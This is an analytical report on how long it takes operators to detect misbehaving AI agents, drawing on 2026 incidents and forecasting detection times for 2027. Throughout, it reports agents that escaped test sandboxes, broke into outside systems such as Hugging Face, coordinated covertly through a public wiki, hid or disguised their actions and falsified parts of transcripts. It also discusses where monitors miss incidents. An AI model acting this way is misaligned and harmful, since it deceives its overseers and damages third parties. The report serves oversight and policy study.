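A victim can know that an agent is responsible without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the model used to attack it was a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. With no operator to call, it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Network addresses don't establish who runs an agent either. Investigators traced some of the activity on the wikis to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which is sometimes used by OpenAI but also by many other companies.

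Some victims have nobody to report an agent's misbehavior. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman report that the affected sites included a chemistry wiki that a teacher set up in 2008, two Polish tech workers' personal sites and a hobbyist site about text editors. None of these sites' owners replied to them. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told them that OpenAI had not contacted him. The German wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

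Two sets of rules could make such a call easier. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to telling users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels that exist. New York's RAISE Act provides for a state reporting system that the public can use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. These channels only help people who realize there is something to report, so they would not have helped a moderator who thought he was deleting spam.

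Platforms that serve many customers are better placed than a single victim to catch a misbehaving agent, because they can compare activity across accounts. But they also have to tell somebody, and PyPI's removal of Claude's package did not alert Anthropic.

The volunteers who found more sites after the first report on the German wiki knew what to look for. Many searched for text that also appeared on the wiki, for similar usernames, or for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. One researcher counted 18 new sites, and the group behind the original report counted 23. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to agreed that there were more than ten.

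### A ranking for four settings

The ranking below orders the channels by how likely each is to lead the operator to recognise the misbehaviour, because detection latency ends at that point. It is a judgement based on how the channels work, checked against the few incidents with published details.

| Setting | Most likely | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored product | Transcript monitor | Users | Security alert |
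| Internal research run | Security alert | Transcript monitor | Retrospective review |
| Agent acting on outsiders' systems | Operator's own monitor or security alert | Retrospective review | Outside victim or platform |
| Slow damage to the quality of work | Users and staff | Retrospective review | Transcript monitor |

In a *monitored product*, such as a coding assistant whose developer checks each action, the monitor can detect actions that the user may never notice, such as the agent opening a file of passwords. Users notice first when they are watching and the damage is obvious, as when a folder disappears. They are less likely to be first when an agent works overnight or starts by itself when an email arrives. The monitor loses its advantage if its alerts wait days for a reviewer.

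In an *internal research run*, there may be no users to notice misbehavior in the agent's finished work. If the run is a hacking test, misbehavior is also harder for a monitor to spot, because the transcript is full of attacks that the agent is supposed to make. Security alerts are therefore likely to catch the agent first, provided that they cover the sandbox boundary. If no traffic is allowed to leave the sandbox, nobody has to judge the agent's intentions to tell that it broke the rule. An alert about activity inside the sandbox, like OpenAI's port sweep, is much easier to explain away.

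The order changes if the operator is wrong about where the boundary is. Anthropic didn't know that its test machines were connected to the internet, so it had no reason to treat their traffic as a violation, and a retrospective review found the incidents. Monitors may become the first channel to catch misbehavior as developers such as OpenAI extend them to research runs.

When an *agent acts on outsiders' systems*, the first signal and the operator's recognition often come from different places. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion about a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the wiki's moderator was deleting posts months before the public knew what they were. How the operator found out is known in four cases of this kind. AISI found out through a security alert, and OpenAI through a security alert and evidence from Hugging Face. In Anthropic's incidents and the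 Medicare portal case, the operator found out through a review. The victim or platform would top a ranking of who sees the effects first.

*Slow damage to the quality of work* gives security tools nothing to detect, because the agent uses the right accounts and the servers keep running. People who know the subject are the most likely to notice, as they did in Wu's system, though it could take them months. Once they find one error, a review of past work may find many more.

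A monitor ranks low for this kind of damage because an agent that mistakenly thinks its work is good will produce a transcript that reads well. It would rank first for shortcuts that the agent describes openly. If an agent deletes a test it cannot get to work and then tells the user that it converted every test, a monitor can compare the deletion with the claim within seconds.

### When the reporting clocks start

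Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents, but every deadline depends on the developer finding out first.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
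| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer learns of the incident or determines that it happened | 72 hours |

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no specific deadlines. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights.

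The EU clock starts roughly at attribution, because the developer has to know that its own model was involved. If the Code covers the Hugging Face break-in, the five days would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the break-in to its own model, to 25 July.

It is disputed whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their summer incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

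OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the wiki doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and the damage to property was slight. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to make voluntary filing easier. Without a filing date, outsiders can't use OpenAI's report to work out when the company knew.

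California's law sets a higher threshold for reporting. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

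KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They think the requirement of higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. Either way, a developer would have to answer several difficult questions about an incident before knowing whether the law required a report, even though reports are partly meant to help answer those questions.

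New York's shorter deadline won't change this, because its law uses the same definition, as does a similar one in Illinois. It is also unclear when the 72 hours begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) counts them from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which describes an earlier text, counts them from when the developer learns of the incident or of sufficient facts. Under the first reading, a developer could investigate for weeks before the 72 hours begin. The state's Department of Financial Services could clarify the rule. Amendments signed in March gave it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

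### Why a deadline cannot speed up discovery

Before a regulator hears about an incident, someone has to discover it and then report it. A deadline that runs from discovery limits only the time to report. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 27 July and a 15-day rule by 8 August. Under either rule, the earliest incident would still have gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

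A reporting deadline that runs from discovery never starts for a developer that never looks for misbehavior. A strict reporting rule could even discourage looking, because discovery brings paperwork and bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has an incentive to assess less carefully.

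Quick reports can still shorten discovery at other companies, as OpenAI's public disclosure did at Anthropic. They might also have drawn attention to OpenAI's own problem earlier. Its responders learned around 27 June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, but a 15-day deadline would have allowed one as late as 12 July, the day after the Hugging Face break-in began.

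However, no rule clearly required a report in June. Under SB 53, developers report to the state, not the public, so other companies might have heard nothing.

A rule would directly shorten discovery only if it required developers to look for incidents. Reporting duties with regular deadlines come closest. California law and the amended New York law both require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If a developer searched all its transcripts for each assessment, an incident that the search could recognise would go unnoticed for at most three months, and about six weeks on average. But a developer could write the summary without searching its transcripts.

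The EU's Code goes a little further, because developers that sign it agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. It also suggests monitoring public forums. Hennis argues that this would have found the wiki posts, but it might not have, because the wiki was obscure and in German, and the Code lets developers choose other methods. The Code also defines this kind of monitoring as starting when a model goes on the market, which may be too late for agents that misbehave during training.

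### Outside auditors and shared reports

The operator usually holds the best evidence of what its agents did, so a victim or regulator can learn only what the operator looks for and shares. Outside auditors could change that if they had access to the transcripts. They could search runs that the operator had no particular reason to examine, check whether its monitors cover every team, and plant test incidents to measure how quickly staff respond.

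METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models and search the training data. That last kind of access could show how often similar incidents had already happened during training.

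An investigation like this could take weeks or months, so it would mostly explain an incident that somebody had already detected. Auditors would shorten detection times only if they also searched for unknown incidents or tested the operator's alerts before anything went wrong.

The independence of outside reviewers is another difficulty. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for access and have to be careful not to lose it. The review of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident. Those questions matter most for detection time.

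A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. California moved towards outside checks this autumn with two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The laws' effect on detection will depend on whether auditors search agents' transcripts.

Sharing reports is an easier way to spread what one operator learns. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and harmless failures of safety measures. To limit the burden, developers could send a short notice first and details later, or combine minor incidents in periodic reports. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

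More reports would also mean more work for the people who read them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53, lists the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. A regulator that receives thousands of minor reports could miss the important one, just as a security team can. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because some state laws restrict what officials can share about developers' internal use of models.

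Reports under the EU's Code should give an incident's start and end dates, while New York's need only the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. Neither has to include the date when somebody first recognised the problem. The time from an incident's start to its report would at least set an upper limit on detection latency, since a developer cannot report an incident before recognising it. If the developer also met the Code's deadline, the true latency would be at most 15 days shorter than that.

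Errors in a shared database can easily outweigh that precision. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. It has at least two entries for the German wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the activity to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. The activity actually began in May 2026, about four months before the public learned of it. An analyst who relied on the entries would count two incidents instead of one, and conclude that one had stayed hidden for more than two years and the other for more than three.

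## What detection times should we forecast?

A misbehaving agent is likely to be discovered within hours if a working monitor reads its transcript, and after weeks or months otherwise. An operator's typical detection time therefore depends mainly on the share of incidents its monitor can catch.

### How agents differ from human intruders

Operators can run a program over every stored transcript to search for misbehaving agents. Anthropic found three incidents this way within a day of starting to look. Breach investigators, by contrast, have to piece together what an intruder did from whatever logs survive.

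Even so, that search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek reports that the search left out the batch of transcripts containing the incident, and that Anthropic came across this batch in August while compiling material for METR. If Anthropic recognised the incident in August, it had gone unnoticed for 26 to 35 weeks, longer than any of the other 2026 cases with known dates.

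Large searches are also expensive. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that by early October, OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI credits to study some 1,300 long transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript, though part of that paid for experiments. Few companies would pay so much to check an agent that seems to be working well.

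Agents can do far more than a human intruder in the same time. A person who works eight hours a day for 14 days puts in 112 hours, and a hundred agents running in parallel can do the same number of hours of work in 67 minutes. Human attackers are also getting faster. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A short detection time is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, especially for agents.

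Many agents don't try to hide, which should make them easier to find than spies. The agents in Anthropic's July report mostly believed they were in an exercise. But some agents do try to hide, such as an OpenAI agent described by SecurityBrief New Zealand that was denied access to something and tried to disguise what it was doing before giving up and following the rules. Wijk and colleagues found agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, and that the agents discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would still have had a good chance of catching them.

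The biggest difference may be that agents stop. A spy who stays in a network for four months could set off an alarm on any day of that time. The January agent stopped when it used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By then it had gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. After that, a live alert had nothing left to detect, so most of the time the agent went unnoticed came after the break-in was over. Dwell-time figures for intruders who stay in a network are a poor guide to cases like this.

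### Can seconds and days go on the same timeline?

Xiao and colleagues' AIR system checks a coding agent's action in about seven seconds, but they object to comparing times for single steps with the dwell time of a whole breach.

They are right that dividing 14 days by seven seconds would be meaningless. But both intervals fit on one timeline if their start and end points are clear. Detection latency starts at the first unauthorised act. Each later act gives the monitor another chance to detect the misbehaviour. The seven seconds measure only how long the monitor takes to check the act it finally recognises.

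Suppose an agent takes one unauthorised step every ten minutes, and its behaviour is so unfamiliar that the check has only a 1% chance of flagging each step. On average, the check would first flag the agent on its 100th step, 16.5 hours after the first. Doubling the chance of flagging each step would shorten that time by more than eight hours, whereas making the check instantaneous would save only seven seconds.

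This also lets us convert step-level results into a daily rate. If the agent takes *n* unauthorised steps a day and the monitor has a small chance *p* of detecting each one, the hazard rate is about *n* × *p*. Here it is 144 × 0.01, or 1.44 per day. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. A monitor that misses a step once may miss it every time, in which case detection could take much longer.

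### Which past cases make the best starting point?

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate. Mandiant's overall median of 14 days is a poor starting estimate for most agent incidents because it includes attackers who announced themselves and mixes intruders who stay for years with criminals who strike within days. The table lists suggested reference classes that more closely match each kind of incident.

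| Kind of agent incident | Reference class | Starting estimate | Main adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers the run | Monitor tests and operators' response targets | Minutes to hours | Longer if alerts wait for a reviewer |
| Agent breaks into a system and remains active | Intrusions that victims found themselves | 9 days | Shorter if many agents take part |
| Agent misuses access it already has | North Korean IT workers and workplace fraud | 4 to 12 months | Shorter if somebody reads transcripts |
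| Agent acts briefly and stops | The operator's own schedule of reviews | Half the time between reviews | Longer if reviews miss incidents |
| Agent quietly does bad work | Failures in Wu's assistant | 13 hours to 60 days | Longer if nobody reads the output |
| Agent hides deliberately for a long time | Espionage cases | 122 days | Depends on whether its reasoning reveals the plan |

The insider figures need the largest adjustment, because an agent can leave a full transcript and acts much faster than an employee. But if its operator neither reads the transcript nor checks the agent's actions, these differences don't speed up detection, and several months is a reasonable estimate.

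For an agent that stops quickly, the operator's search schedule is a better guide to detection time than any dwell-time study. With a perfect search every 90 days, the average wait is 45 days. If each search catches only 80% of incidents, the average rises to about 68 days, because some incidents are found only by a later search.

### Adding up the channels

Several channels can discover the same agent, so a forecast has to combine them. The simplest way is to give each channel a constant hazard rate. If security alerts have a rate of 1/20 per day, an undiscovered agent has about a 5% chance of being discovered by an alert in the next day, however long it has been active.

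Call the rates *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, and their sum *H*. To survive for *t* days, the agent has to escape every channel on every one of those days. If the channels work independently, the chances multiply, which means the rates add:

chance of remaining undetected after *t* days = exp(−*t* × *H*)

The median latency is the time at which this chance reaches one half:

median = ln 2 / *H*, or about 0.69 / *H*

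In any short period, channel *i* has a chance of discovering the agent proportional to *h*ᵢ, and all the channels together have a chance proportional to *H*. So the chance that channel *i* is the first to discover it is:

chance that channel *i* comes first = *h*ᵢ / *H*

Two detection channels with rates of 1/10 and 1/30 per day have a combined rate of 4/30 per day. The median latency is then 5.2 days, and the faster channel detects the misbehavior first three times out of four. Without the slower channel, the median would be 6.9 days.

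### A worked example

The rates below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI agents.

Suppose a monitor can catch 80% of an operator's incidents, and half of those come to light within an hour. The other 20% depend on three slower channels:

- Security alerts have a rate of 1/20 per day.
- Outsiders, such as victims and platforms, have a rate of 1/40 per day.
- Retrospective reviews have a rate of 1/90 per day.

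These three rates add up to 0.086 per day, so the uncovered incidents have a median latency of 0.69 / 0.086, or about 8 days. Security alerts come first in 58% of them, outsiders in 29% and reviews in 13%.

To get the latency for all incidents, we add the two groups together. With *t* in days, the share still undetected is:

0.8 × 2^(−24*t*) + 0.2 × exp(−0.086*t*)

The share still undetected falls to one half after about 1.4 hours, the overall median. The first term is practically zero after a day, so the slow cases come almost entirely from the second. The share falls to 5% when exp(−0.086*t*) reaches one quarter, after about 16 days. An operator could therefore truthfully report a median of under two hours even though one incident in twenty went undetected for more than two weeks.

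| Share of incidents the monitor can catch | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 days | 29 days | 48 days |
| 80% | 1.4 hours | 16 days | 35 days |
| 95% | 1.1 hours | 9 hours | 19 days |

The median detection time rises sharply when coverage falls below half, because the typical incident is then detected through a slower channel. The median is about 2.5 hours at 60% coverage and about 2.1 days at 40%.

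Speeding up the monitor does much less for the worst cases. If the monitor took a minute instead of an hour at 80% coverage, the median detection time would fall to about 1.4 minutes, but the 95th percentile would still be 16 days. Doubling the rate of security alerts would cut the 95th percentile to 10 days and leave the median almost unchanged. An operator worried about long incidents should therefore extend its monitor to more runs or improve the slower channels.

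"Coverage" here means the share of incidents that the monitor reads and flags and a reviewer then recognises. This can be much lower than the share of activity the monitor reads. OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic is outside its monitoring, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If a monitor read 99.9% of incidents and flagged 90% of those, and reviewers judged 80% of the alerts correctly, coverage would be about 72%. OpenAI's figure also does not measure monitoring of research runs like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

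### How well does the model fit the 2026 cases?

OpenAI's timeline offers a rough check of the rate for security alerts. It shows three alerts in the 55 days between the agents' first internet access through Artifactory and OpenAI's recognition of the Hugging Face break-in, or about one every 18 days, which is close to the assumed rate of 1/20 per day.

But only the third alert led OpenAI to recognise what its agents had done, so the rate of recognition was about 1/55 per day. Using that rate in the example raises the uncovered median from 8 days to about 13. One incident is too little evidence to establish the rate, but it shows why a forecaster should count only the alerts that somebody understood.

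The other cases fit the example poorly. Counting the January incident, six cases have known or roughly known latencies, from about 3 days at AISI to at least 26 weeks at Anthropic. In the example, an uncovered incident would have less than a 1% chance of lasting eight weeks, as the Medicare portal case did, and about a one-in-six-million chance of lasting 26 weeks.

If we fit a single constant detection rate to the six cases, using the middle of each range, the mean detection time is 75 days and the median is 52. The 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about 39 to 205 days if the cases were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the Hugging Face break-in prompted several of the searches.

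The six cases are also probably a small fraction of all incidents. Cross reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity by early October. The published cases are unlikely to include agents that were caught quickly or those that are still hidden.

The most likely reason for the poor fit is that many agents stopped before a slower channel could catch them. Suppose an agent that no monitor covers is active for six hours. At the assumed rates, security alerts and outsiders together have only about a 2% chance of discovering it in that time. If neither can discover it after it stops, only a review can, and the median latency rises from 8 days to about two months, which is close to the 52 days in the real cases.

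This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because we assumed the review rate of 1/90 per day, and AI developers were not searching their old transcripts at any steady rate before July.

### Where constant, independent rates fail

Scheduled reviews don't detect incidents at a constant rate. If an operator searches every 90 days and catches 80% of what is there, 20% of incidents remain undetected after 90 days, whereas a constant detection rate of 1/90 per day would leave 37%. For scheduled reviews, a forecaster should use the actual review dates and the share of planted incidents that reviewers find.

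Detection rates also differ between incidents, which makes long latencies more common than a single average rate suggests. The longer an agent has gone unnoticed, the longer it is likely to remain so. In the example with 80% coverage, a new incident has a median latency of 1.4 hours. An incident that has gone unnoticed for a day is almost certainly one that the monitor can't catch, so its median remaining time to detection is 8 days.

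The channels may miss the same incidents. Two channels that each miss 20% of incidents would together miss only 4% if their misses were unrelated, but they could miss the same 20% if both depended on the same incomplete log. Similarly, Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that their test machines were offline. When channels depend on the same mistaken belief, adding up their detection rates makes detection look faster than it is.

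Discoveries can also come in clusters, as they did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so a constant rate might match the average over several years but be wrong in nearly every month.

Finally, some incidents may never be discovered. If one in twenty leaves no record that any channel can use, the 95th percentile has no finite value, compared with 16 days in the example. Forecasts should therefore state both the median and the share of incidents expected to be discovered within a year.

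The rates will also change as models and monitors improve. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a model of whether human oversight of AI development can keep up, with separate quantities for detection coverage, correction speed and new ways of escaping detection. In the model, plausible changes in these and other inputs could lead oversight to either succeed or fail, so a rate estimated in 2026 should not be used for long without rechecking.

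### Forecasts for 2027

The forecasts below predict how long operators will take to recognise incidents that begin in 2027. They combine the model with judgement about each setting. Each range should have about a 70% chance of containing the true figure, which includes incidents that are never made public but excludes those that are never discovered.

| Setting | Assumed effective coverage | Median latency | 90th percentile |
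|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored product | 60–90% | 1 to 10 hours | 8 hours to 16 days |
| AI developer's internal research run | 40–80% | 1.4 hours to 16 days | 2 to 5 months |
| Agent acting on outsiders' systems | 20–45% | 1 to 6 weeks | 5 to 6 months |
| Business agent with no transcript monitor | None | 1 week to 4 months | 1 month to more than a year |
| Slow damage to the quality of work | Low | 2 to 8 weeks | 3 to 12 months |

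An incident that affects outsiders belongs in the third row even if it began in a research run.

For *monitored products*, we assume that half of the covered incidents are noticed within one to four hours. OpenAI's response targets would make an hour possible for serious alerts, but less serious ones will probably take longer. For incidents that aren't covered, we use the 8-day median from the worked example, because these agents often keep running and have users who may complain.

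Misbehavior in *internal research runs* should be detected much faster than in 2026. OpenAI has extended its monitors to training and tests, and is working on a system that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Anthropic is adding real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). But the batch of transcripts that Anthropic overlooked shows that a developer can easily believe its coverage is complete when it is not. The range for the median is therefore wide, from less than two hours at 80% coverage to 16 days at 40%, because unmonitored runs are likely to end before anyone notices the misbehavior and then wait about two months for a review.

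Coverage is likely to be lower when an *agent acts on outsiders' systems*. An operator that knew its agent could reach those systems would usually watch or block the connection, so many of these incidents will come from connections the operator doesn't know about. Victims may notice sooner, but they often won't know whom to call. The forecast allows for some improvement on 2026, when four of the six known detection times were probably six weeks or more.

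The *business agent with no monitor* has the widest range because it could behave like a noisy intruder or a quiet insider. An agent that overloads a server might be caught within days, while one that reads personnel files with a valid account could go unnoticed for as long as the North Korean workers Mandiant reported on.

*Slow damage to quality* is least suited to the model, so this forecast comes mainly from Wu's system. The upper end is longer than anything he recorded because few companies have an owner who reads the output as closely as Wu does, and because workplace fraud typically lasts a year.

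The median in the second row would change most if developers published good measurements of their coverage. Evidence that monitors caught 80% of planted incidents in every research environment would justify a forecast of a few hours. A catch rate of 40% would make two weeks more realistic.

### How to score the forecasts

A forecast about all incidents is hard to check because outsiders see only the published ones. Forecasts are easier to check when the question has a clear public answer, so the following probabilities are judgements about what will be public by 31 December 2027.

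| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI developer discloses for the first time an agent incident that began before July 2026 | 90% |
| An operator discloses an agent incident that it took more than 180 days to recognise | 80% |
| Among incidents that begin in 2027 and have both dates published, more than half have a latency under 14 days | 65% |
| A transcript monitor is the first channel in at least half of the incidents that begin in 2027 and have a published channel | 45% |
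| An AI developer publishes detection times for incidents it planted in its own research runs | 35% |

The first probability is high because old incidents are still coming to light. In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). The third probability is higher than the forecasts for unmonitored agents might suggest because the count includes an incident that begins in 2027 only if somebody discovers it by the end of that year. The third and fourth forecasts should resolve as undecided if fewer than five incidents qualify.

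The *Brier score* is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the statement turns out to be true and 0.64 if it is false, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasts of detection time need a method that also counts incidents nobody has discovered yet. Planted incidents make this possible. Suppose one forecaster expects a median detection time of 8 days and another expects 52, and both assume a constant detection rate. An operator plants two incidents. Staff discover one within two days but have not discovered the other after 30.

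| Outcome | Probability from the 8-day forecast | Probability from the 52-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered within 2 days | 16% | 2.6% |
| Still undiscovered after 30 days | 7.5% | 67% |
| Both | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The 52-day forecast does slightly better because it gave the pair of outcomes a higher probability. With more incidents, multiplying the probabilities (or, more easily, adding their logarithms) would show which forecast was more accurate. Leaving out the undiscovered incident would have made the 8-day forecast look about six times as good as the 52-day one.

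Small samples can't test forecasts of the longest detection times. If the forecast's 90th percentile is correct, one incident in ten should exceed it on average, but in a sample of ten there is about a 35% chance that none will. Anywhere from zero to three incidents above it would be consistent with the forecast.

Public databases are a doubtful source for the dates. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places three incidents between April and July, which is too broad a range for calculating a latency. The entry is dated 1 September, at least five weeks after Anthropic recognised the incidents, so using that date as the time of discovery would overstate every latency by at least that much. Forecasters should therefore look first to operators' own reports and use databases mainly to find cases.

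The total number of incidents is also missing. US congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not answered his question about how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether three long incidents are most of the total or a tiny part of it.

A final score should wait at least another year, so that slow incidents from late 2027 have time to appear. EleutherAI proposes applying new auditing methods to older models to see how much misbehaviour the original audits missed, and it found signs in Anthropic's published model reports that newer audits do uncover more. In the meantime, an operator could do a similar check on detection times by running its latest monitor over its 2027 transcripts in 2028. If the new monitor found many more incidents, the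 operator's reported coverage for 2027 would have been too high and its median latency too short.
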